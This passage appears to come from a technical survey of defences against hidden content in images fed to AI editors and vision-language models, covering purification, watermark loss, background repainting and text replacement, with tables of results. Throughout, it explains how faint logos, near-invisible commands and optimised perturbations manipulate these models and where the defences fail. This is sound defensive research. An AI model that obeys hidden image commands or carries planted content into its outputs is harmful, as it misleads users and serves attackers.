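Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 colour values, into a code of 16,384 numbers. Each position in the code represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels with just four numbers, which is too few to record most of a random fine pattern. A flat shift of two levels across the logo requires only a tiny change in those four numbers, repeated at each position, and the encoder doesn't round small changes away as JPEG does. The decoder might still fail to reproduce the shift, since training penalises an error of two levels very little. Small text is more likely to be damaged, because a letter 8 pixels high falls within one or two positions. A perturbation optimised against this particular encoder survives encoding because it is designed to distort the code, and the decoder then draws the image from that distorted code.

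An editing model prompted to reproduce an image has a wider bottleneck because it can usually access every part of the source while it generates the output. Only its training determines which details it copies. This access helps preserve the user's face, but it may also preserve a faint logo.

A written description passes by far the least information to the generator. A caption of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 200 bytes, while a 768-pixel-square picture has nearly 1.8 million colour values. The caption cannot reproduce a pixel pattern, but it can name what the pattern shows. If the captioning model detects a faint star and writes "Mercedes-Benz logo", the generator will draw the logo in full. The captioning model is itself a VLM, so a near-invisible command in the image could make it write the attacker's words instead of a description. Large-scale illusions would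 mostly be lost, because VLMs rarely detect them at full size.

The advantage of a caption for the defender is that hidden content has to become readable text before it can go any further, and a person or a filter can check that text. But the new picture shows different things, because a caption such as "A woman in a green coat by a window" doesn't preserve the woman's face, the cut of her coat or the view outside. This may be acceptable for a stock illustration, but hardly for a photograph somebody wants to edit.

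### VAE-Trans and EditorClean

The best evidence on the other two routes comes from *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, in which Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the perturbations that owners add to protect their images. They built one purifier from an autoencoder and another from an image generator, and trained both on about 2,000 public images with added random noise. The training data included no protected images.

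VAE-Trans keeps the decoder $D$ of an existing autoencoder and retrains its encoder. The new encoder $\tilde E$ learns to give a noisy image the code that the original encoder $E$ gives the clean one:

$$\mathcal L = \frac1d\,\|\tilde E(x+\eta)-E(x)\|_2^2, \qquad x_{\text{pur}} = D(\tilde E(x_a))$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise, $d$ is the number of entries in the code, $x_a$ is the protected image and $x_{\text{pur}}$ is the purified image. Training takes about an hour on one consumer graphics card.

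EditorClean uses FLUX.1 Fill, an inpainting model with 12 billion parameters. The model receives a two-panel image with the source on the left, and a fixed instruction to draw the same scene on the right without the noise. Zhao and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights for this task, about 0.1% of the model's size, in roughly four hours. Before purifying an image, EditorClean adds random noise to disrupt any finely tuned pattern. Purifying one image takes about a minute.

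The tests covered six protections, each of which could change any colour value by up to 16 levels. PhotoGuard distorts the autoencoder's code, AdvDM and SDS interfere with denoising, and DiffusionGuard targets the early denoising steps. MIST is meant to prevent style imitation, and AdvPaint is built for inpainting. The researchers optimised all six against the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, then made edits with that model and with version 2.0.

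The table shows the results for version 1.5. Each figure is the average PSNR between an edit of the processed image and the clean-edit reference:

| Protection | No purifier | JPEG | VAE-Trans | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.70 dB | 16.27 dB | 16.38 dB | 18.53 dB |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 dB | 16.94 dB | 17.30 dB | 19.35 dB |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 dB | 18.35 dB | 17.66 dB | 19.32 dB |
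| MIST | 14.57 dB | 16.32 dB | 16.84 dB | 17.87 dB |
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 dB | 16.39 dB | 16.88 dB | 17.52 dB |
| SDS | 16.03 dB | 16.98 dB | 16.99 dB | 19.14 dB |
| None (clean image) | – | 22.23 dB | 17.55 dB | 19.58 dB |

EditorClean improved the match by 2.8 to 5.5 dB, with similar gains on version 2.0. For AdvPaint it came within about 0.2 dB of its own result on clean images, so very little of the perturbation's effect can have remained. For PhotoGuard and MIST the gap was about 2 dB. Adding more noise before purification raised the match for PhotoGuard to 18.31 dB but lowered it for DiffusionGuard to 18.87 dB, so a defender who doesn't know which perturbation an image contains can't choose the best noise setting for it.

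Zhao and colleagues call the 19.58 dB in the last row the clean-image baseline, which makes the results look better than they are, because EditorClean had re-rendered those clean images too. The researchers fixed the editor's random seed, so a clean image left alone should reproduce its reference edit almost exactly. The 19.58 dB therefore measures how much EditorClean changes the edits of clean images, typically by about 27 levels per colour value. Some of that difference arises because an inpainting model can draw something different after a small change in its input. Even so, JPEG compression changed the edits of clean images less, at 22.23 dB.

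The damage that re-rendering does to the image matters more as the hidden signal gets weaker. When Zhao and colleagues halved the perturbation limit to 8 levels, EditorClean scored about 19.4 to 19.7 dB against every protection, close to the highest score its own damage allows. JPEG compression scored higher against DiffusionGuard, at 20.31 dB to EditorClean's 19.43 dB, and nearly as high against AdvPaint. A minute of re-rendering may therefore achieve little more against a faint optimised perturbation than a few milliseconds of compression.

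The advantage of re-rendering was clearer on Step1X-Edit, a newer editor that works from instructions without a mask. Zhao and colleagues optimised PhotoGuard, AdvDM and MIST directly against it. The edits matched the clean-edit reference at 17.7 to 20.1 dB without a purifier and at 22.6 to 23.0 dB with EditorClean. JPEG compression lowered the match for PhotoGuard images from 20.1 to 16.9 dB.

### Why a second model removes the perturbation

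Zhao and colleagues explain their results by model mismatch. A perturbation has less effect on a model other than its surrogate, so that model responds mostly to what a person would see in the picture and generates a version without the perturbation. In image classification, a perturbation that fails to transfer to a second model has no effect there, but in a chain of generative models the second model's output also replaces the protected image, so every later edit starts from a clean picture.

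The Step1X-Edit results support this explanation. Step1X-Edit and FLUX.1 Fill are both diffusion transformers, unlike the older Stable Diffusion models, yet perturbations optimised on one did not survive the other. The researchers also gave unpurified protected images to five widely used editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro. All five produced edits that looked about as good as edits of clean images, although this comparison is based on examples rather than scores.

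It is harder to say how much of EditorClean's lead over the other purifiers comes from mismatch, because EditorClean is also a far larger model and adds noise first. An adaptive attacker would optimise against FLUX.1 Fill itself, but none of the protections was optimised this way.

### A logo has meaning to every model

These experiments are relevant to attackers' content because purification works the same way regardless of who added a perturbation or why. In both cases, the purifier receives a clean image plus a faint perturbation, and it succeeds if the next edit matches the clean-edit reference. An attacker who optimises a perturbation against one editor should therefore expect a different model to weaken it, as happened to the owners' perturbations.

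The hidden logo doesn't fit this pattern. Sun and colleagues didn't optimise it against any model, so there is no mismatch to exploit. It is a recognisable shape, and editing models from two companies responded to it. Zhao and colleagues attribute EditorClean's success partly to the way it prioritises a picture's meaning over its fine pixel detail, but a model that does this could just as well keep a logo.

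EditorClean's training data and added noise also offer little reassurance. The training pairs contain only random noise, so the model does not learn from them to remove a flat shape. The noise added before purification has a standard deviation of 0.10, or at most about 26 levels per pixel. For a logo of 59,000 pixels at an offset of 2, the pooled signal-to-noise ratio is still about 19, so an ideal detector would find the logo very easily.

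The re-rendering model is a diffusion transformer, like the generator that Sun and colleagues struggled to train on faint logos. The same tendency to ignore weak patterns might make it leave the logo out. Editors like Gemini and GPT seem a poorer choice, because Sun and colleagues describe them as better at preserving fine local detail.

### The purifier reads the hidden content too

Re-rendering has a circular weakness, because the model meant to remove the hidden content must first process it and may respond exactly as the editor would have. It might leave the logo out, copy it faintly into the new picture, or paint it visibly onto something. A faint copy passes the attack on to the editor. If the model paints the logo visibly, the defence has carried out the attack before the user has asked for any edit.

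The closest measurement comes from the hidden-logo study, where Gemini rendered the Mercedes-Benz star far more often when the edit added a car than when it added a bag. An instruction to reproduce the picture names no new object, so the rate might be closer to the low one for bags, but a picture that already contains an unbranded car gives the model an obvious place to put the star. The figures show that the danger is real, but they come from instructions to add an object and count only visible logos. They therefore don't measure how often a re-rendering model would make the logo visible when asked for a plain copy, or how often it would pass the logo on unseen.

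Using the same editor to copy the picture and then edit it looks especially unwise. A logo that the editor overlooks while copying can still affect the edit when the user's instruction mentions a car. Generating the new picture from a text description avoids this if the captioning model misses the logo, because the new picture then has no trace of it.

### Destroying hidden messages

Steganographic data is much easier to remove than a logo, because its receiver has to recover exact values. In *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023) compared an autoencoder, SUDS, with a diffusion purifier, DM-SUDS. They hid whole pictures inside 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, using last-digit replacement and two neural hiding methods. After purification, they tried to recover each secret picture and measured the correlation between the result and the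 original secret, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. They counted the secret as removed at 0.30 or below. Their results are reported as correlations rather than extraction-failure rates.

Both purifiers passed that test for all three hiding methods, with correlations of at most 0.25, but DM-SUDS preserved the visible photograph better. It reached a PSNR of 24.9 to 26.7 dB and met the researchers' standard for image quality each time. SUDS reached only about 23 dB and never met the standard, because its autoencoder's bottleneck removed too much of the photograph along with the secrets.

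On larger photographs, 128 pixels across, DM-SUDS reached 28.4 dB against one of the neural methods. It reached 28.9 dB against PRIS, a method designed to survive JPEG compression, but the recovered secret's correlation was 0.30, exactly at the limit. Fewer than half of the noise settings between 25 and 1,000 steps removed the secret while keeping the photograph good enough. At 25 steps, a hidden boat was still visible in the recovered picture. The denoiser removed secrets less reliably when Robinette and colleagues ran it without adding noise first.

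A later method, from *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (Frants and Agaian, 2025), destroys messages with far less damage to the image. Frants and Agaian tested it on Pulsar, which hides data in the random choices a diffusion model makes while generating a picture. Their purifier adds a single step of noise to the image, calculates which small change would then most disturb a standard denoiser's reconstruction, makes that change, and denoises once. The colour-aware version computes one direction of change for each pixel's red, green and blue values together, to avoid coloured specks.

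The table gives results for 64 images of 256 by 256 pixels, each carrying an 8,192-byte message. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, and lower values mean a closer match.

| Processing | Extraction failed | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | – | 0 |
| One noise and denoising step | 7.8% | 50.5 dB | 0.0008 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.1% | 43.4 dB | 0.0028 |
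| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 37.5 dB | 0.0126 |
| Change per colour channel, size 0.005 | 98.4% | 46.5 dB | 0.0021 |
| Colour-aware change, size 0.01 | 98.4% | 46.3 dB | 0.0022 |

The deliberate change is clearly what destroys the messages, since a plain noise and denoising step left most of them readable. The benefit of treating colours together is much less clear. Frants and Agaian compare the two versions at the same step size, where the colour-aware one does less damage to the image. But the simpler version at half that step size destroyed as many messages and left the image marginally closer to the original.

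The purifier made 63 of 64 extractions fail, against 57 for JPEG at quality 90, which is a small advantage in absolute terms. It takes 83 milliseconds per image, while JPEG takes about 2. The test covers only one hiding method, and its definition of failure is unusual. An extraction counted as successful if no more than 48% of the bits were wrong, although guessing would get 50% wrong. The researchers say this threshold matched the point at which Pulsar's error correction worked.

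None of this applies to the faint logo. The purifier changed colour values by only about 1.2 levels on average (a PSNR of 46.3 dB). That is enough to scramble a message that depends on exact noise, but a shape two levels brighter than its surroundings would remain almost unchanged.

### Watermarks lost along the way

A purifier that removes faint signals also removes those added for a good reason. Invisible watermarks are the main example, and how well they survive depends largely on the kind of re-rendering.

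The location of the signal also plays a part. As *AWPD* (2026) describes, Stable Signature fine-tunes the generator's decoder so that every picture carries a binary signature, while Tree-Ring puts a pattern of rings into the frequencies of the random noise from which the picture grows. Google's SynthID goes directly into the pixels. *GaussMarker* (2025), which proposes a watermark of the same name, compared several of these on images from Stable Diffusion 2.0. The table gives detection scores, where 1 is perfect, after a pass through an autoencoder trained for image compression and after several rounds of noising and denoising with a diffusion model:

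| Watermark | Autoencoder | Diffusion regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 0.510 | 0.011 |
| Tree-Ring | 0.984 | 0.136 |
| Gaussian Shading | 0.991 | 0.075 |
| GaussMarker | 1.000 | 0.853 |

Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, which both start from the initial noise, survived the autoencoder almost intact, and a second autoencoder gave nearly the same results. Repeated diffusion regeneration almost erased them. GaussMarker was the most robust, but its own designers ran the test. Stable Signature did worst in this test, yet it survived UnMarker, a filter-based removal attack, with a perfect score, while Tree-Ring fell to 0.021. A watermark that resists one kind of processing may therefore fail against another.

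*Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its own watermark withstood a pass through the generator's autoencoder and a single diffusion regeneration. It also found Gaussian Shading slightly more robust than Tree-Ring under both, whereas the GaussMarker test found Tree-Ring slightly more robust after regeneration. The two tests regenerated images differently, which probably explains the disagreement. Neither comparison includes SynthID. Test designers have also begun to repeat the regeneration, and *SpecGuard* (2025) lists two and four consecutive diffusion passes among its attacks. A service that passes images through several purifiers would subject their watermarks to something similar.

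A surviving watermark doesn't prove where an image came from, either. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) describes an attack in which a forger processes one watermarked picture with a different diffusion model and then generates new pictures that the genuine detector accepts. The forger needs neither the secret key nor access to the original generator.

### Owners' protections and signed records

Re-rendering also removes the protective perturbations that artists add to their pictures. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to imitate three artists' styles from protected pictures and had CLIP classify the results by style. When the protection was MIST, with perturbations limited to 8 levels, CLIP recognised the right style in 0.7% of the imitations. Cleaning the protected pictures with EditorClean raised this to 99.3%, close to the rate for unprotected pictures, and plain JPEG compression raised it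 to 90.3%. An editing service that purifies every upload for its users' safety would therefore unintentionally disable these protections. *A Survey of Defenses against AI-generated Visual Media* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats purification as a threat to protective perturbations.

A service can limit the loss by checking for watermarks before it purifies an image and recording what it finds. The record can go in signed metadata, using a standard such as C2PA, which attaches verifiable information about how a file was made and edited. The service can't reuse the original signature, because re-rendering changes the pixels that signature covers. But it can sign a new record stating that it received an image with a valid history and re-rendered it.

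Metadata can replace a watermark only while it stays with the file. It is lost when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a website that strips metadata, whereas a robust watermark may survive both. Metadata also can't replace a protective perturbation, because a signed request not to imitate an artist has no effect on a model that ignores it. A valid signature doesn't show that an image is free of hidden content either. The dishonest generation service in the handbag case could truthfully sign its portraits as its own work even though they contain faint logos.

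## Finding and repainting suspicious regions

Region repainting replaces only the parts of an image where hidden content is likely to be and leaves the rest unchanged. This avoids the small changes that re-rendering the whole image would make to the user's face or product. But the defence has to find the right regions, because anything hidden elsewhere reaches the downstream model intact.

Sun and colleagues built such a defence against their own attack, which uses a faint logo. Nobody else seems to have tested a defence against a logo that faint.

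### Repainting the background

The defence processes a picture before the editor receives it. SAM2 Large, a segmentation model with 224 million parameters, creates a mask of the smooth background. FLUX.1 Fill, the inpainting model on which EditorClean is also based, then paints a new background inside the mask, following a generic prompt about cleaning and restyling the image. The repainted picture goes to the editor with the user's instruction.

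The defence repaints the plain areas it finds in a picture. An attacker can choose a logo of any shape but has little choice about where to put it, since editors rarely pick up a faint logo unless the area around it is plain. The defence can therefore be applied without knowing which logo the attacker used, or whether the picture contains one.

Sun and colleagues considered having a multimodal model look for hidden logos instead, but rejected this as too expensive. They point out that GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million tokens in May 2026, while GPT Image 1.5, the editor, cost $8. But a yes-or-no check may need far fewer tokens than an edit, so these prices don't show how the total costs compare. Sun and colleagues don't report how long their own defence takes to run, but EditorClean took about a minute per image with the same inpainting model. They call their defence lightweight because commercial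 editors are probably much larger.

Repainting does have a real advantage over re-rendering, which is clear from the general form of inpainting that Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, set out. With $x_a$ for the attacked picture and a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, the result is

$$\hat x = (1-M)\odot x_a + M\odot G\big((1-M)\odot x_a,\; M,\; c,\; \varepsilon\big).$$

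Here $G$ is the inpainting model, $c$ is the prompt, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The model receives the picture with the masked part blanked out, so a logo inside the mask can't influence the new pixels. Re-rendering lacks this protection. EditorClean, for instance, gives the same model the entire source picture to copy.

If the mask covers the whole logo, the logo's strength shouldn't matter, because repainting removes an offset of 10 levels as completely as an offset of 2. When a logo still appears in the edit, either the mask missed some of it or one of the models drew a logo unprompted.

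### What the success rate means

Sun and colleagues report an average mitigation success rate of 87.4% at an offset of 2 and 81.4% at an offset of 10 across the six logos. For pictures from poisoned models, the rate was 92.3%.

The judge, Qwen3-VL, probably looked at the edited picture, though the paper doesn't confirm this. Sun and colleagues define success as the absence of a logo in "the image after mitigating", which taken literally means the repainted picture before any edit. But they suggest that Apple's logo had the lowest success rate because the model can render such a common logo even without a hint, as it did most often for Apple in the test without an attack. That test measured edits, so the comparison makes sense only if the mitigation test did too.

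On that reading, the defence at an offset of 2 would have cut the share of suitable edits showing the logo from 52.3% to 12.6% with Gemini, the study's default editor. The rate without an attack was 2.7%, so the attack's own contribution would fall by about four fifths, from 49.6 to 9.9 percentage points. With 600 edits, the sampling error on the 12.6% is under three points, so the remaining gap isn't due to chance.

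The success rate also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because it counts attacks that would have failed anyway. A defence that did nothing would have scored 47.7% with Gemini and 63.5% with GPT. It would have scored 85% for the Mercedes-Benz star from a poisoned model, which Gemini rendered in only 15% of cases. The 92.3% is therefore not necessarily better than the 87.4%. The defence reduced Gemini's rate from 44.2% to 7.7% if the 92.3% covers only pictures in which the poisoned model had planted a logo, and by less if it also covers pictures without one.

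If the judge was given the repainted picture before editing, none of these subtractions is valid. The 87.4% would then depend on whether Qwen3-VL can detect a logo that differs from its background by two levels, and a logo it missed could still influence the editor.

At an offset of 10 the logo is visible, so the segmentation model may treat it as an object and leave it out of the mask, which could explain the lower rate. However, the undefended attack also succeeds more often at higher offsets, so the share of attacks that the defence stops may have fallen by less than the rate did. Sun and colleagues argue that users would probably notice such a logo anyway.

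### Hidden content outside the mask

The tests were easy for the segmentation model because the dishonest service asks for empty space in the middle of the picture and puts the logo there, so any reasonable background mask will cover most of the logo. Somebody who alters an existing photograph could instead put the logo on a plain coat, a car door or a tablecloth. These surfaces are as smooth as a wall, but a background mask doesn't cover them.

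A defender could extend the mask to every smooth surface, but would then repaint objects the user wants to keep, such as a coat or a car. The defender would also need a rule for choosing those surfaces, because SAM2 outlines regions without labelling them as background or smooth. Sun and colleagues don't describe how they selected regions from its output.

The same approach is promising against near-invisible text. Nagaraja and colleagues used a segmentation model to find uniform surfaces for their hidden commands, and a defender could run the same search and repaint those surfaces. Repainting the background would be much less effective against optimised perturbations, which often cover the whole image, including the subject. A large-scale illusion has no separate region to repaint, because the entire scene forms the hidden shape.

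*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests an image-repair defence for VLMs against an adversarial patch in infrared images. The attack succeeded in 94.3% of cases without a defence, in 45.3% when the repair had to work without the patch's location, and still in 24.7% when it was given the location. A patch isn't hidden in the way a faint logo is, but the 21-point difference between the two repair results suggests that much of a repair method's success depends on finding the right region.

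### What a new background costs

The defence repaints the background of every picture that has a plain area, including the great majority that contain nothing hidden. Sometimes the user won't care, but a product photograph may need a backdrop in the company's exact colour, a designer may have left a smooth area for a headline, and the smooth area in a holiday picture could be the sunset. Such backgrounds are more likely to change if the prompt asks for restyling.

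Inpainting models can also add things that nobody requested. Wang and colleagues tested several of them on 2,000 pictures of interiors, landscapes, buildings and other scenes, with masks covering 20% to 80% of each picture. They counted how often the new area contained an object that the surroundings gave no reason to expect:

| Inpainting model | Cases found by a VLM | Cases found by people |
|---|---|---|
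| Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompt "background" | 675 | 274 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 72 | 27 |
| FLUX.1 Fill with the researchers' correction | 50 | 5 |

If every count covers all 2,000 pictures, FLUX.1 Fill added an object in 1.4% to 3.6% of cases. Even at this low rate, a service that repaints every upload would add an object to thousands of pictures in every few hundred thousand. The rate could differ for Sun and colleagues' defence, which uses a different prompt and often has to fill most of the frame.

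Wang and colleagues trace the problem partly to training. The model learns to restore randomly masked pictures from captions that may not mention the objects under the mask, so it learns to add objects that the caption doesn't mention. Shadows and similar objects nearby can also cause this. Changing the prompt helps, but the best prompt varies from picture to picture, which is a drawback for a defence that uses one generic prompt.

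Their correction replaces the prompt with a prediction from a masked autoencoder, a network trained to guess missing parts of a picture with the smallest average squared error. When several fillings are possible, the best guess is their average, in which an object that appears in only a few of them almost disappears. This prediction is blurry, so the researchers use it to guide FLUX.1 Fill rather than as the final picture. The method would suit a defence against hidden logos, because the most predictable filling for a gap in a plain wall is more wall.

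Repainting can also leave a visible seam. The inpainting model's autoencoder shifts colours slightly, and the codes the model generates differ from those of real images. In a fully generated picture the shift is the same everywhere and hard to notice, but next to original pixels it can appear as an abrupt change in brightness or hue. Wang and colleagues retrained the decoder to match colours across the boundary. Together with their other changes, this lowered FLUX.1 Fill's score for colour jumps at the mask's edge from 69.4 to 48.8.

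Seams could affect security as well as appearance. If the mask leaves out a faint logo but covers the wall around it, a colour shift in the new wall would increase the logo's contrast. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a shift of only two levels could double the logo's offset from the wall.

Sun and colleagues measured quality only with CLIP, by comparing the repainted picture with its original prompt. The average score hardly changed. It rose for strong logos, which they attribute to removing a visible blemish, and fell more for the poisoned model's flower pattern than for the other logos. CLIP would give much the same score to a portrait in front of a grey wall and the same portrait in front of a blue one, unless the prompt mentioned the wall. The scores also come only from attacked pictures, so the effect of repainting on clean pictures is unknown, and they don't cover the user's edit.

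The study also doesn't compare its defence with a simpler one. Ordinary JPEG compression would probably leave the logo in place, but a defence that has a mask could, for example, fit a smooth colour gradient to the background and paint that instead. A linear gradient has three adjustable numbers per colour channel, far too few to reproduce a star. If the logo covers an eighth of the background at an offset of 2 levels, it shifts the fitted colour by a quarter of a level on average, and no outline remains.

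The fitted gradient would take milliseconds and never add an object, though it would lose soft shadows and the texture of plaster or cloth. It might do nearly as well as FLUX.1 Fill on the solid backgrounds requested in the attack. Testing both methods with the same masks would show how much of the success comes from a large inpainting model and how much from discarding the background pixels.

### Replacing text without losing the answer

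A plain wall carries little information, so a defence can discard it. Removing text is riskier because the user's question may be about the text. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) addresses this problem for visible text that misleads a VLM, such as a note reading "dog" on a photograph of a cat. Its results also help with hidden text, since a defence that finds such text still needs something to put in its place.

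The researchers first asked whether it is enough to change how the text looks. They took 600 attacked images, each with a question, and altered only the misleading words. Changes of appearance included blur, lower contrast and a different font. Changes of meaning included substituting a vaguer word or random letters, and also erasing the text. On two open VLMs, average accuracy was:

| Text in the image | Accuracy |
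|---|---|
| Misleading text, unaltered | 57.1% |
| Changed appearance | 64.6% |
| Changed or erased meaning | 86.6% |
| Clean image | 88.9% |

The changes in appearance were mild. For example, the contrast change kept 65% of each stroke's value, and the rotation was only 6 degrees. The experiment therefore shows that a model will follow misleading text that remains readable, but not that a stronger filter would fail. It also suggests that defences that only weaken hidden text may fail, because some VLMs can read very faint letters.

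The choice of replacement word also matters. In a second experiment with 1,810 images, Lu and colleagues varied whether the new word was relevant to the question and whether it fitted the picture. Words related to neither the question nor the picture worked best, but a word that fitted the picture did little harm if it was irrelevant to the question.

QuISE, the resulting defence, starts by having the VLM read the text in the image while PaddleOCR, a text-recognition program, locates it. The VLM then picks out any text that could affect its answer. An inpainting model erases this text, and the VLM chooses two unrelated replacements for each piece from a fixed list of abstract words. A text-editing model writes them into two copies of the image. The VLM answers the question for the original image, giving $y_0$, and for the two copies, giving $y_1$ and $y_2$. The final answer is

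$$\hat y = \begin{cases} y_1 & \text{if } y_1 \text{ and } y_2 \text{ are valid and equal,}\\ y_0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An empty answer or a refusal doesn't count as valid. With the cat photograph, both copies should produce the answer "cat", which then replaces "dog". If the user asks what a street sign says, the copies contain two different wrong words and should produce different answers, so QuISE keeps the original answer.

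Lu and colleagues tested four VLMs on 8,558 attacked images each. The recovery rate is the share of attack-induced errors that QuISE corrected. The harm rate is the share of correct answers on attacked images that QuISE changed to wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | With QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
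| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

A defence that only prompts the model to first inspect suspicious text had recovery rates between 19% and 29% and harm rates between 2% and 13%. QuISE is clearly better, but it leaves a quarter to a third of the attack's errors uncorrected.

The harm rate covers only attacked images, so it does not measure how much QuISE lowers scores on clean ones. On 1,000 clean images whose questions require reading, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 80.5% of its usual score with QuISE. The agreement rule fails when the model gives the same wrong answer for both copies, perhaps by guessing from the rest of the scene. On pictures of aircraft, food and everyday objects, the three open models lost no accuracy. Most of these pictures probably contain no text that QuISE would edit.

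Lu and colleagues also tried localised deletion, which erases the text that QuISE would replace and uses the model's answer for the erased image. Its accuracy under attack was within 2.5 points of QuISE's on the three open models. But on reading questions about clean images, it kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of the models' performance than QuISE did, because the model can't read erased text and localised deletion has no rule for returning to the original answer.

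The agreement rule appears to account for nearly all of this difference. With one replacement and no agreement rule, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 40.5% of its reading score, about the same as with deletion, because a wrong word on a sign is no more useful than an empty sign. The rule reduces security only slightly, since the single replacement had a recovery rate of 76.5%, less than three points above QuISE's. Requiring three copies to agree raised the retained reading score to 83.2% and lowered the recovery rate to 72.4%.

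If PaddleOCR misses faint hidden letters that the VLM can read, QuISE has no location to edit and returns the original answer, which may be the one the attacker wanted. Written commands are another risk, because the VLM that reads and selects the text is also the model they target. Lu and colleagues tested text that misleads a model about what a picture shows, so their results cover neither case.

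QuISE would also need changes before it could protect an image editor. Two edits of a picture are never identical, so the defence would have to compare them some other way, such as by checking whether the same logo appears in both. With a VLM, the altered copies can be discarded once the model has answered, but an editor's user keeps the edited picture and would see any replacement words in it.

### Suppressing regions inside a model

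Another defence leaves the image unchanged and blocks some of the information the model takes from it. A VLM turns an image into a sequence of tokens, which are lists of numbers that mostly describe small patches. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) set short runs of these tokens to zero in images with optimised perturbations. Zeroing most runs made no difference to the attack, but a few runs were essential to it.

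Their defence, gradient token masking, looks for these essential tokens by giving each token $e_j$ a score:

$$s_j = \big\|\nabla_{e_j}\,\|h_1\|_2\big\|_2$$

The vector $h_1$ is the model's internal state just before it produces the first word of its answer. A token scores high if a small change to it would strongly affect the size of that vector. The defence sets the highest-scoring 5% of tokens to zero, and the model then answers.

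On three open VLMs, this defence cut the average success rate of one family of attacks from 90.5–99.6% to 0–1.6%. An answer took 3.50 seconds, compared with 3.28 without a defence and 7.22 with DiffPure. The defence did worse when the attacker's text began with the word the model would have produced anyway, with 24.6% of attacks still succeeding in a test of that case.

The appendix shows that the defence lowers performance on clean images, although the main text claims virtually no loss. Qwen2-VL-7B's score on MM-Vet, a general test of VLMs, fell from 62.3 to 56.8, and its accuracy on questions about tiny objects in large photographs fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. Some loss is expected because the defence removes the most influential 5% of tokens from every image, and in a clean image those tokens may well describe what the user asked about.

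Token masking doesn't require guessing where an attacker would hide something, so it could in principle catch content on the subject that a background mask would miss. However, it requires access to the model's internals, so a separate service placed in front of Gemini or GPT couldn't use it. Zhang and colleagues tested it only against optimised perturbations, and only on models that produce text. A large, faint logo may affect many tokens, so removing 5% of them might leave enough of the shape for an editor to draw it.

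## What the defence does to the edit the user wanted

Suppose a user uploads a portrait and asks an editor to add a handbag. A defence that processes the portrait first can do damage in three ways. It can change the input image, for example by softening the skin or replacing the background wall. It can make the edit fail or turn out differently, leaving no bag or one that floats beside the hand. It can also cause changes in parts the user wanted left alone, such as the face or the coat.

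The user sees only the edited picture, and damage the defence does to the input doesn't always reach it. If the defence alters a wall, the change disappears when the user asks for a beach in the wall's place, but remains when they ask only for a handbag. A change to the input that nobody would notice can also lead the editor to draw a different handbag from the one it would have drawn without the defence.

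In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a purified image's similarity to the clean image was a poor predictor of edit quality. The purifiers they compared included JPEG compression and GridPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean an image in overlapping patches. On pictures protected by DiffusionGuard, GridPure's output was much closer to the clean image, with an LPIPS distance of 0.117 against 0.232 for JPEG. Yet edits made from the JPEG output were closer to the edit made from the clean image, at 18.35 dB against 16.58 dB for GridPure.

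On pictures protected by MIST, GridPure also came closer to the clean image than EditorClean did, but led to worse edits. When Zhao and colleagues ran GridPure on pictures with no perturbation, the edits still matched the reference at only 16.61 dB, barely better than the 16.08 dB for MIST. This suggests that GridPure itself caused most of the mismatch, whatever it did to the perturbation. That explanation is simpler than their conclusion that removing the adversarial signal matters more than restoring the pixels.

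### What the common measures miss

PSNR averages squared errors over the whole picture, so changes to a small area hardly affect it. If a face fills 2% of a picture and a defence shifts every pixel of the face by 30 levels and nothing else, the mean squared error is 0.02 × 30² = 18 and the PSNR is 35.6 dB. Brightening the whole picture by 8 levels gives a worse score, 30.1 dB, though few users would object. PSNR also falls sharply when a textured object moves by a pixel or two, which people rarely notice.

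The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures $a$ and $b$ in small windows, using the mean brightness $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ in each window:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

A score of 1 means the images are identical. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas, but they also make SSIM barely respond to the hidden logo. With the usual values, a window inside a logo at an offset of 2 scores above 0.999, and a window cut in half by the logo's edge scores about 0.98. Researchers often compute SSIM in greyscale, as *Edit-GRPO* (2026) does, so a coat that turned from red to a green of the same brightness would still score 1.

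LPIPS runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and adds up the weighted differences between the network's internal responses. It tolerates small shifts better than PSNR. But it also averages over the picture, so one wrong digit on a price tag barely changes the score.

CLIP similarity can compare a picture with a text or another picture. DINO similarity compares only pictures, using an encoder trained on images without captions, and is usually better at telling apart two objects of the same kind, such as two dogs. Both reduce a whole picture to one list of numbers, which may not capture details such as fine print or the exact shape of a buckle.

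The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures rather than two pictures. It takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each set's features in a recognition network:

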